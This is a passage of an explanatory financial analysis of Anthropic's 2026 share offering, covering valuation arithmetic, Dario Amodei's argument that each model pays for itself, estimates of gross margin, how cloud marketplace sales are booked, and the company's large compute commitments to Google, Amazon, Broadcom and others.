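The accounts don't show how much the public benefit duty has cost so far. The nearest thing to a sacrifice of profit is the $2.0 billion donation match, but a company without that duty could run the same program. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will slow down alone, and he reads the filing as committing Anthropic to most restraints on frontier development only if the whole industry accepts them. If he is right, the duty threatens profit less than competition does.

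### How much the share price assumes

Gruber writes that the offering "only makes sense" to someone who believes that Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. He compares this belief to the rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

By a rough estimate, the price requires less than that. According to Ingram, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If a mature Anthropic were worth 25 times its annual profit and kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $240 billion a year to justify that valuation, about three and a half times the third quarter's rate.

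Investors also want a return for waiting. If they expect 10% a year and the company takes five years to mature, the required revenue rises to about $390 billion. Stratechery warns of "endless dilution," meaning that Anthropic will keep issuing new shares. If the number of shares also grew by 5% a year, the required revenue would reach about $490 billion, seven times the recent rate.

Few companies have ever sold that much in a year, but a lab could conceivably do it by selling very good software to ordinary businesses. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, is fairer than Gruber, calling the business remarkable and saying that a great deal has to go right to justify the price. Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of the shares, but this is weak evidence that the price was right. As Ingram points out, experienced investors ask for far more than they want when they expect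 to receive only a fraction of their order.

Some buyers do count on a much larger payoff. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is*, a note by the pseudonymous investor The Blind Squirrel (2026), disputes a saying among venture capitalists that "the average of zero and infinity is infinity." The saying borrows from expected value, which multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. If one payoff is infinite, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any price. But by the same reasoning, an investor needs only one share, since one share of an infinitely valuable company is worth an infinite amount.

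The Blind Squirrel therefore replaces infinity with $120 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If Anthropic would otherwise be worth nothing, a 1.25% chance of reaching that value would justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, before discounting for the wait. The existing business is worth something, so a buyer could accept a lower chance. But the valuation depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. A 0.5% chance of the $120 trillion is worth $600 billion, and a 2% chance is worth $2.4 trillion.

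## The case that each model already pays for itself

Optimists have an argument that doesn't depend on a $120 trillion payoff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab's yearly accounts make a sound business look bad because they subtract the cost of a much larger model from the income of an existing one. On this view, each model makes money, and the company loses money only because it keeps starting bigger ones.

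### Every model as a separate company

Amodei gave the best-known version of this argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his example, which uses invented round numbers, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the lab also trains a successor for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on a third model. The last row of the table extends the example by a year, assuming that the third model also brings in twice what it cost and that the fourth costs no more than the third.

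| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion loss |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |
| 2026, if training costs level off | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion profit |

The losses grow about tenfold from 2024 to 2025 even though every model earns twice what it cost. Once the training bill stops growing, one year's profit covers all the earlier losses and leaves $1.1 billion. If the lab instead spent $100 billion on its fourth model, it would lose $80 billion in 2026.

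Suppose a model costs *T* to train and earns *r* dollars, after the cost of serving customers, for each dollar spent on training. Its successor costs *k* times as much to train. In the year when the first model earns and the lab trains the second, the lab takes in *r* × *T* and spends *k* × *T*. Its result is (*r* − *k*) × *T*, which is a profit only when *k* is less than *r*. In Amodei's example *r* is 2 and *k* is 10, so the lab loses eight times what the first model cost to train.

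A model pays for itself if *r* is above 1, but the company makes a profit only if *r* is above *k*. A lab with an *r* of 2 and a *k* of 10 can end its losses by holding its training budget steady, but a lab with an *r* of 0.5 would still lose money on every model if it did the same.

Amodei argues that *r* should stay at 2 when the training bill rises tenfold because customers pay in proportion. A model that costs ten times as much to train might perform like a smart PhD student instead of a smart undergraduate, and he reports that drug companies often consider the PhD-level model worth about ten times as much. The argument depends heavily on this anecdote, which comes from a seller. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the interview, points out that the lab must also stay ahead of open-weight models long enough to collect the money.

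Amodei described two ways the growth could end. In the better one, models reach the largest practical size, training costs level off and the lab becomes very profitable, as in the last row of the table. In the other, models stop improving just after the lab has paid for a bigger one. Suppose the $10 billion model is no better than its predecessor and earns the same $2 billion. If the lab then goes back to training $1 billion models, it makes $1 billion a year and needs about nine years to recover its earlier losses. Amodei treats such an overshoot as a one-time cost. That is fair for the industry as a whole, but an individual company would have to survive the loss.

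### Adding the cost of serving customers

The 2025 example leaves out serving costs, which is why Amodei called it "cartoonish". If serving took half of revenue, *r* would fall from 2 to 1 and each model would only just recover its training cost. Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40% in December 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). At that margin, *r* would be 0.8 and every model in the example would lose money.

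In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a new example that included serving costs. A lab trains a model for $1 billion, and the next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve. The model makes a profit of $2 billion over its life, and *r* is 3. The lab still loses $7 billion that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

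This answers the objection, but partly by changing the other numbers. The model now brings in four dollars of revenue for each dollar of training, up from two, and has a gross margin of 75%. Even with a 40% margin, it would pay for itself, at an *r* of 1.6. Whether a model pays for itself therefore depends as much on its revenue per dollar of training as on the lab's gross margin.

In the same interview, Amodei described a lab that has stopped growing. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving. The serving half supports $150 billion in revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. The rule gives the same answer, with an *r* of 2 and a *k* of 1. In a steady state like this, a lab makes money before other costs whenever training's share of its compute spending is smaller than its gross margin. Here training's share is 50% and the margin is 67%.

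### How long a model earns

In both examples, a model earns money for a full year. Patel objected that a lab that stopped training new models would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model.

The best outside test of this claim is an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by Sevilla and colleagues, writing for the research institute Epoch AI. They treated GPT-5 as OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025, about four months. They estimated that in that time OpenAI took in $6 billion from all its products and spent $4 billion on serving, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

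GPT-5 therefore had an *r* of about 0.4. At half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to pay for itself. Collison had suggested to Amodei that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months, but Amodei declined to confirm this. If GPT-5's payback time was roughly in that range, the model lasted less than half as long as it needed to. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

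Free users explain some of the shortfall, as they accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025. Leaving them out would raise *r* to about 0.8, still below 1, and OpenAI presumably serves them because some later become paying customers. Including other costs lowers the estimate. Sevilla and colleagues found that after staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even before any research spending. On that basis, GPT-5 would not have paid for itself however long it lasted.

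Models' short lives also weaken Amodei's explanation for a lab's losses. If a lab pays for a model in one four-month period and earns from it in the next, training costs have little time to grow from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. That is an increase of 80% in a year, or about 20% every four months. With an *r* of 0.4, OpenAI would have lost money even if its research budget had not grown at all.

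One reasonable reply is that customers who signed up for GPT-5 usually stayed when GPT-5.2 arrived, so the money spent on GPT-5 kept producing income after the model was replaced. Sevilla and colleagues add that even a loss-making model can attract customers and investors, and that the research behind it informs later models. They don't find GPT-5's losses alarming, because fast-growing technology companies often lose money for years. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year. But this is an argument about future models and doesn't show that GPT-5 paid for itself.

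### Research that never becomes a product

OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for the earlier GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total when experiments are included. Counting only the final run would make GPT-5 look much cheaper than it was.

Amodei compared the business to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten, then a hundred, though he added that the numbers in that industry don't really work this way. The comparison also helps his critics, because a drug company has to recover the cost of its failed drugs from the few that reach patients, and investors wouldn't accept accounts that left out the failures.

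Including all research in *T* is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to say which model a given experiment belongs to. OpenAI's researchers used what they learned from the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 to build GPT-5, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 should bear part of those models' cost. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to decide, so they counted the research from the four months before GPT-5's launch.

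Their method suggests the most defensible form of the argument. Let *T* be everything a lab spends on research in one period, successes and failures alike, and let *r* be what the lab earns from customers in the next period per dollar of *T*. This avoids dividing research spending between models. The result still shows whether research pays for itself after a delay, though it no longer measures the profit of any single model.

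### What happens if a lab stops scaling

Labs earn the promised profit only when training costs level off, and Patel's objection applies fully in that case. A lab that holds its training budget at $10 billion while a competitor spends $100 billion will probably lose its customers.

Amodei replied that every lab's growth in compute will have to slow eventually, because compute is growing about threefold a year, while he expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10% or 20% a year. Returns to training also diminish. If a lab with $100 billion of compute raised training's share from 50% to 70%, it would spend $20 billion more on training and use 1.4 times as much compute, but the model would be only slightly better. The lab might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

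*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if no lab could raise the money to train the next generation of models, the labs could go on selling their existing ones, because customers would have nothing better to switch to. A single lab that stopped training new models while others continued might lose its customers to a competitor.

A comment under the post explains why fast growth makes it so hard to profit. Suppose a lab has a 50% gross margin and uses half its compute for serving and half for research. The gross profit from serving pays for the research, so the lab breaks even. Now suppose the lab expects to need three times as much compute next year and wants to use as much compute for research this year as it will use for serving next year. Research alone would need one and a half times all the compute the lab has now. In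 terms of the rule, *r* is 1 and *k* is 3, and the lab loses twice its original research budget.

A weak point in the industry-wide reply is that labs may not run out of money at the same time. Google can fund research from its other businesses, so it could keep scaling after Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic's investors would then find that their company was not viable even though the industry was.

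Amodei expects competition to leave labs some profit. He cited the Cournot model from economics, in which a few firms each decide how much to sell, given what the others are selling. Suppose the most any customer would pay for a unit of AI work is $10, demand rises steadily as the price falls, and each unit costs $2 to serve. A monopolist would charge $6, and three equal firms would charge $4. The price would fall close to $2 only with a very large number of firms. He also cited cloud computing, where three or four companies make money even though their products differ less than AI models do. The cost of entry keeps others out of that market.

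The comparison is plausible, particularly while compute is scarce and labs can't quickly expand their sales. If labs had spare capacity and sold nearly identical models, a price war between even two of them could push the price down to cost. The $2 margin in the three-firm case also has to pay for research. Amodei accepts that labs will compete to raise their research budgets, so a lab could earn a healthy margin on serving and still make no profit.

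Patel also doubted that a steady state is possible. He argued that a lab can charge only for the difference between its model and the next best one, so it has to keep making progress forever. Amodei disagreed. He thinks models differ in style and in the work they do well, and that customers would keep paying for those differences. Neither had much evidence, since no frontier lab had yet tried to operate without improving its models.

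### Do the 2026 accounts fit the rule?

The rule is arithmetic, so any company's accounts satisfy it once someone has chosen what counts as *T*. But the accounts can show whether *r* was above 1, as Amodei claimed, and whether Anthropic's losses shrank because *k* fell or because *r* rose.

Anthropic's compute figures combine training with serving, so the estimates below use Amodei's assumption that each takes half. The estimates compare each period's income with the previous period's training compute. The first version of *r* deducts only serving costs, and the second also deducts staff, sales and everything else.

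| Period of income | Period of training | *r* after serving | *r* after all other costs | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | 0.8 | −3.7 | 3.1 |
| First half of 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 4.2 to 4.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 |

On these estimates, Anthropic's research did not pay for itself in 2025. Even before other costs, *r* would have reached 1 only if training had taken about 56% of compute in both years, and no constant split gives the twofold return in Amodei's first example. He was describing the industry in round numbers, but his example implied a better return than Anthropic was getting at the time.

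In 2026 his claim came true. Each dollar spent on training in late 2025 returned about $1.50 within six months, after all other costs. Whatever the exact split of compute, *r* stays above 1 in all the 2026 rows as long as training took at least a fifth of it. Some of the other costs are researchers' pay, which arguably belongs in *T*, but even if every cost except serving counted as research, *r* would be between 1.5 and 1.9.

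Anthropic was profitable in the second quarter because *r* exceeded *k*, and made a small loss in the third because *r* did not. If it had held its training compute at the second quarter's level, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in the third quarter.

However, Amodei had expected profit to come when training bills leveled off, and they have not. Anthropic's losses shrank because *r* rose instead. The Chinese business site Huxiu, summarizing the October filing, gives compute costs as 1,056% of revenue in 2023, or about $0.43 billion. Compute costs then grew more than fivefold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. They grew by 60% to 90% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a pace that would multiply them by about seven or more in a year, though the high price of short-term capacity accounts for some of the increase.

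This makes the evidence more fragile than it looks in the table. A lab controls *k* through its budget but doesn't control *r*, which depends on customers. The method also attributes all of a period's income to the research just before it, including sales from older models, the coding tool Claude Code or a general surge in demand for AI. If that surge ended, *r* would fall at once, and Anthropic would already have paid for the next round of training.

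### Losses by choice

Several commentators think that Anthropic could report larger profits if it wanted to. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) joked that the company's 8% operating margin in the second quarter was a mistake, since it had meant to grow faster, and that it corrected the mistake in the third. Hobart thinks that industries that need a lot of capital tend to support several large companies, as cloud computing does, and expects such companies to go public with big losses while they build.

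The third quarter partly supports this reading. Anthropic chose to buy expensive short-term compute to keep growing, but the $2.0 billion donation match had nothing to do with growth. Amodei had also told Patel not to expect a single turning point after which a lab stays profitable. He said Anthropic might make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

Hobart gives a reason to think that *r* could stay high. The heaviest business users of Claude Code, those at the 95th percentile, spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it. Some of the software they write also calls an AI model. A programmer who uses Claude to build a trip planner pays once for the coding, and the planner's owner then pays for AI every time somebody plans a trip. The model would then keep bringing in income long after the original sale, provided the owner doesn't switch to a cheaper one.

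In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis took the idea of reinvestment further. Brookhart, Huang and Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, expected Anthropic to reinvest its superior margins in new models that would extend its lead over closed and open competitors. Their base case, if Anthropic kept executing well, was that it would become the first company worth $6 trillion. The profit forecast in their title proved correct on the adjusted measure but not on the operating measure.

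Anthropic has the means to keep investing. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. Anthropic could therefore survive one model that failed to pay for itself, and perhaps several.

But a lab's accounts would look the same whether it reinvested everything by choice or because it would otherwise lose its customers. Brookhart and colleagues describe the spending as a way to extend a lead, while skeptics see it as necessary to stay in the market. A lab could settle the question only by cutting its research budget and seeing how its customers responded, and none of the leading labs has a reason to do this.

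### AI that speeds up AI research

The most ambitious optimistic argument is that recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz identified as Anthropic's core plan, will change the cost of research itself.

In the rule, this could either lower *k* or raise *r*. If a lab spent $1 billion on its current model, has an *r* of 3, and needs to spend $4 billion on the next model, it loses $1 billion. If AI researchers halve the cost of an equally good successor, *k* falls from 4 to 2 and the lab makes $1 billion. Or the lab could still spend the $4 billion and get a much better model, which would raise its income the following year.

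Claude Code, a leading product and a commercial success for Anthropic, came out of the company's attempt to speed up its own research. Early in 2025 Amodei decided that coding models had become good enough to accelerate a lab's work noticeably, and he encouraged employees to experiment with them. An internal tool spread quickly through the company, which then released it as Claude Code. Anthropic's programmers still give the company fast feedback on what the model does badly. Claude Code is far from a model that can design its successor, however.

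Faster research helps a lab's profits only if its competitors don't get the same benefit. If every lab halves the cost of a given improvement, each can spend the savings on an even better model, and *k* goes back to 4. Customers would benefit greatly, possibly without any gain for shareholders.

Patel also objected that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which would become abundant, and that new research methods already spread between labs very quickly. Amodei answered that coding is moving fast but other parts of AI research are not. He conceded that if models could build models by themselves, the ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage. He expects that only long after AI has become extremely capable, and he thinks it would affect every industry, not just AI labs, but an investor in Anthropic would still lose the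 profits.

The argument also conflicts with Amodei's reasons for expecting training budgets to level off, which depend on extra research soon bringing diminishing returns. If AI-run research compounds, so that each advance makes the next one easier, labs have strong reason to invest more in it, and a lab that held back would quickly fall behind. Patel put it to Amodei that fast progress should push labs to spend more than half their compute on research and make no profit. Amodei replied that returns diminish only once a lab is already spending something like $50 billion a year on research.

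Both could be right at different times, with a costly race first and stable budgets later. During the race, a lab could still make money by raising its income faster than its training costs, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. The first lab to automate its research might do this for years if its lead kept growing. A lab that came second would have spent nearly as much on its model and would have much less time to earn the money back.

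## Whether serving customers is profitable

Cheaper research can make a lab profitable only if customers bring in more than they cost to serve. If serving them loses money, growth increases the losses. A lab with a gross margin of minus 10% loses $10 million on sales of $100 million and $20 million on sales of $200 million, before training costs. At Tern's margin of 60%, the same growth raises the money available for training and other costs from $60 million to $120 million.

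Anthropic clearly made money serving its customers in 2026. How much it made is less certain, because the company reports a single compute expense for serving and training.

### From the price of a request to what the lab keeps

A customer pays 24 cents to have Claude Opus 5.5 summarize a 50,000-token contract: 20 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output. Each output token costs five times as much as an input token because it takes more work to produce. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it writes, the chips have to read the entire model and the growing record of the conversation from high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce and expensive. Labs spread this cost by processing many customers' requests together, called batching, so that each reading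 of the model serves all of them.

Anthropic doesn't publish the cost of its chip time, so every figure in this example except the price is invented. Suppose the request uses 6 cents of chip time. The lab pays for its chips around the clock but uses them only 60% of the time, so idle capacity adds 4 cents to the cost of the request. If the customer buys through a cloud marketplace that keeps 20% of the price, another 4.8 cents goes to the cloud company.

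| Cents per request | Sold directly | Sold through a marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Chip time used | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Idle capacity | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Cloud partner's share | none | −4.8 |
| Left for training, staff and profit | 14.0 (58%) | 9.2 (38%) |

If the chips were busy only 30% of the time, the request would have to cover 20 cents of chip costs. The lab would then keep 4 cents on a direct sale and lose almost a cent on a marketplace sale. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the lab to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Unlike the airline, a lab can move some of its idle chips to research.

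### What Anthropic discloses

Before the October filing, Futurum Group told investors to look for a gross margin. Anthropic's results don't include one, because the company groups its expenses by type (compute, staff, sales and partnerships). Strauss and O'Reilly list other missing figures, including how many tokens Anthropic processes, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They want the SEC to require these figures from AI labs under common definitions. The SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report their output, average sale price and average production cost.

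The compute total still sets a lower limit on the margin, since serving can't have cost more than all of Anthropic's compute. Sacra puts third-quarter compute expense at $9.86 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The next table shows the gross margin under different splits of compute expense between serving and training.

| Share of compute used for serving | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
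|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 71% | 81% | 77% |
| 50% | 20% | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| 60% | 4% | 57% | 71% | 65% |
| 100% (lowest possible margin) | −60% | 28% | 52% | 42% |

These margins leave out the cloud partners' share, which probably falls under sales, marketing and partnerships. That expense was 19 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had used all its compute for serving and paid all 19 cents to partners, it would still have kept 26 cents of each dollar. Subtracting the whole payroll too would leave about 6 cents. Serving was therefore profitable in that half-year, however Anthropic divided its compute.

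The lower limit doesn't show whether serving customers was profitable in earlier years. In 2025 it was profitable only if it took less than about 63% of Anthropic's compute. In 2024 the threshold was only about 16%, so skeptics may well have been right that serving customers lost money that year.

The evidence on how Anthropic split its 2025 compute spending between training and serving is weak. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note*, written before the filing, puts training spending that year at $4.1 billion. That is 56% of the compute expense Anthropic later reported, and it leaves $3.2 billion for serving, which implies a gross margin of about 30%. Anthropic's December 2025 projection, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, was about 40%. The difference is roughly $0.5 billion of compute, which the cost of serving free users might explain if Anthropic left it out of its projection.

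Either way, the margin has improved. Even the lowest possible figure for the third quarter of 2026, 42%, is higher than the 40% projected for 2025.

### Why outside estimates ran from 44% to 85%

In June 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. It took Anthropic's projected compute cost of 56 cents per dollar of revenue and treated the other 44 cents as gross profit. This counts training as a cost of serving customers, so it gives the lowest possible margin, not the most likely one. The same method gives 52% when applied to the actual second-quarter results.

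SemiAnalysis put the margin at over 70%. Its analysts, Brookhart and colleagues, model a lab's finances by product, price tier and type of customer to try to isolate the cost of serving customers. Outsiders can't check most of the model's assumptions. The analysts say a Wall Street Journal article confirmed their figures, but they also sell the model to investors.

The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things, and both could be right. If total compute costs 56 cents per dollar of revenue and serving costs 30 cents, the other 26 cents goes to training. Serving would then take 54% of compute spending, close to the half that Amodei assumed in his example of a lab that has stopped growing.

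The highest figure, 85%, comes from the title of Palazzolo's article in The Information about the October filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that were the gross margin on all sales in the first half of 2026, serving would have cost only $2.4 billion and training would have taken 73% of compute. The compute total doesn't rule this out, but it is far from an even split between training and serving. A margin of around 70% is easier to reconcile with both the accounts and Amodei's description.

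Rolfes's estimate is more useful for following the trend. He noted that Anthropic was paying a discounted price in the second quarter for chips at Colossus, SpaceX's data center complex, and would pay the full $1.25 billion a month from July. He argued that the second-quarter improvement was structural if compute costs kept falling relative to revenue after that, and a result of timing if they rose.

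By Rolfes's method, the cost of serving customers rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. That was still below the first quarter's 72 cents, so a little over half of the earlier improvement remained. Rolfes had also calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50% by the same method, and the third quarter's 42% was near the bottom of that range.

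The labs have found these margins hard to predict. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that both companies' forecasts were wrong. According to the *Private Company Research Note*, Anthropic's serving costs for 2025 were 23% over plan. If the 40% projection already included that overrun, Anthropic originally planned for a margin of about 51%.

### How Anthropic books sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

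Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the customer's full price as revenue.

The choice affects the margin as well as revenue. The margin also depends on the category in which a lab puts the expense. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much each partner keeps. The table below uses an assumed share of 20% for the first half of 2026 and counts half of compute costs as the cost of serving customers. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

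| Treatment of the partner's share | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price as revenue, partner's share as a sales expense | 16.29 | 4.47 | 11.81 | 73% |
| Full price as revenue, partner's share as a direct cost | 16.29 | 6.04 | 10.25 | 63% |
| Only the lab's share as revenue | 14.72 | 4.47 | 10.25 | 70% |

Anthropic's operating loss would be the same in all three cases. Its accounts probably resemble the top row, because it lists sales, marketing and partnerships as a separate expense. An estimate based only on compute therefore makes serving look more profitable than it is. The safest figure for comparing Anthropic with another lab is gross profit after subtracting the partners' share.

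The partners' true share could be quite different from 20%, but it can't have averaged more than 41% of marketplace sales. That is what they would have kept if all $3.17 billion of sales, marketing and partnership expenses had gone to them.

Gross booking also makes growth look faster when customers move to marketplaces, though the effect is small next to Anthropic's actual growth. If partners took 20% of sales made through them, Anthropic would have kept about 98 cents of each dollar of recorded revenue in 2023 and 90 cents in early 2026. Rolfes raises a related concern about how loyal customers appear. If a customer spends the same amount but the cloud company takes a larger cut, Anthropic earns less from that customer but records the same revenue.

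### Price cuts against cost cuts

The margin rises only when the cost of serving falls by a larger percentage than the price. Tern charges $1.00 for a unit of usage that costs 40 cents to serve, so its gross margin is 60%. The last column shows how much more usage it would have to sell after each change to earn the same gross profit as before.

| Change | Price | Cost | Gross margin | Gross profit per unit | Usage needed |
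|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0.40 | 60% | $0.60 | 1.0 times |
| Price and cost both fall 20% | $0.80 | $0.32 | 60% | $0.48 | 1.25 times |
| Price falls 30%, cost falls 50% | $0.70 | $0.20 | 71% | $0.50 | 1.2 times |
| Price falls 50%, cost falls 30% | $0.50 | $0.28 | 44% | $0.22 | 2.7 times |

Tern can earn less money even when its margin rises. This happens in the third row unless customers use 20% more. In the bottom row, Tern would need 2.7 times as much usage to make up for the price cut, and its serving costs would nearly double. PitchBook makes the same distinction about real price cuts, treating them as a subsidy to customers unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips offsets the lower price.

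Price cuts in the third quarter reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 3.4%. If half of compute went to serving, the cuts lowered the gross margin by about one percentage point, from 72% to 71%. The margin fell about five points in total from the second quarter, so most of the decline came from compute costs rising faster than usage. Strauss and O'Reilly estimate that compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter, compared with 64% in the second.

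Average prices can also fall when the price list stays the same, because customers can choose a cheaper model. At the prices Sacra lists, the 24-cent request costs 12 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 60 cents on Fable 5.1. When a customer finds that Sonnet is good enough, Anthropic loses half the revenue from that work. Its margin might not change much, since smaller models generally cost less to run, but it would have less money to spend on training.

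Better chips produce more tokens for the same money, and better software lowers costs further by letting a lab process more requests at once. Anthropic charges less for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. A lab can run these jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle, so it can make money on them even at the lower price.

Some future improvement in operating margin may come from accounting. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service but is increasingly leasing the equipment, and it treats those leases more like investments. Under US accounting rules, part of the payments on such a lease can count as interest, which a company deducts after calculating operating profit. Operating costs could therefore fall relative to revenue even if the chips were no cheaper.

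### Agents, subscribers and free users

Agents increase both sales and costs, though not always in proportion. An agent normally resends the conversation so far with every call. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the agent sends about 5 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At Opus 5.5's list price, that input would cost about $20.

Prompt caching avoids most of this repetition by saving the model's earlier work, and Anthropic charges less for input that it can reuse. Caching raises the margin if it cuts Anthropic's costs by a larger percentage than it cuts the customer's bill. Each output token also costs more to produce in a long task, because the chips read a longer record of the conversation, but the customer pays the same price per token.

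At the hypothetical cost of 10 cents a request, a subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month for Claude Pro becomes unprofitable after 200 requests a month, or about seven a day. An agent that made 100 such requests per task would use up the $20 in two tasks, and a $200 Max subscription would cover 20 tasks.

Labs limit these losses with usage caps and extra charges. Anthropic announced that from 15 June 2026, automated use of Claude through its developer tools would be charged at full API prices against a separate monthly credit, while ordinary chats and coding sessions would still be covered by the subscription.

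Rolfes guessed that margins might be only 15% to 25% on high-volume API customers and more than 60% on light subscribers. The first range is too low as an average for customers who pay by usage. In the first nine months of 2026, those customers brought in $26.3 billion, and Anthropic's entire compute bill was $18.8 billion. Even if serving them had used all of that compute, leaving none for subscribers or training, Anthropic's margin on them would have been 28%. Some large customers with discounts could still be in Rolfes's range.

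Free users cost money to serve. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no advertising business in the October filing and no plan to start one, so free users add to Anthropic's revenue mainly by becoming paying customers later.

OpenAI's accounts suggest how large this cost can be. Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5 imply a gross margin of about 33% with free users included. If free users account for 40% to 50% of serving costs, excluding them would raise the margin to between 60% and 67%. Anthropic's cost is probably much smaller relative to its sales, because it has concentrated on businesses, while ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. A lab can report a higher gross margin by counting free use as marketing, so comparisons need to treat free use the same way for both companies.

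### If demand slows

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's fixed cloud commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed.

Suppose Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower but its compute bill had stayed the same, with half of that bill going to serving customers. Its gross margin would have fallen from 71% to 64%, which most companies would still consider healthy. But the revenue left after paying for all compute would have fallen from $7.1 billion to $3.7 billion, less than half of the roughly $7.7 billion in other operating expenses that quarter.

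## Whether Anthropic can pay for the computing it has ordered

The compute bill in that example was about $9.9 billion for the quarter, and contracts Anthropic has already signed will make it much larger. Payments of $69.8 billion are due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion). With the money from its share sale, Anthropic could probably keep paying until the summer of 2030 even if revenue never grew again. But to cover the payments from revenue while spending the same share of sales on compute as in the first half of 2026, it would need nearly three times its present sales.

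### What Anthropic has promised each partner

Anthropic listed six partners in the September draft. Most of the terms below come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the full Reuters report. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and each yearly average is the amount divided by the length of the contract.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
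|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least 111.1 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 15 | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon (cloud) | 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11 | Similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft (cloud) | 31.4 | November 2026 to May 2033 | 5 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | Five-year leases | 32 | Only after a default |
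| xAI (Nvidia chips) | up to 84.5 | Through 2029 | 23 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| AMD (chips) | over 20 | — | — | — |

The Broadcom leases are for TPUs, Google's AI chips. These leases are the largest commitment and among the shortest, so they add more to the yearly bill than the Google and Amazon cloud contracts combined. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. In the draft, the company describes the Google terms this way: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.1 billion and get no computing for it. Anthropic could make up for a year of low spending later if the minimum applies to the whole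 contract rather than to each year.

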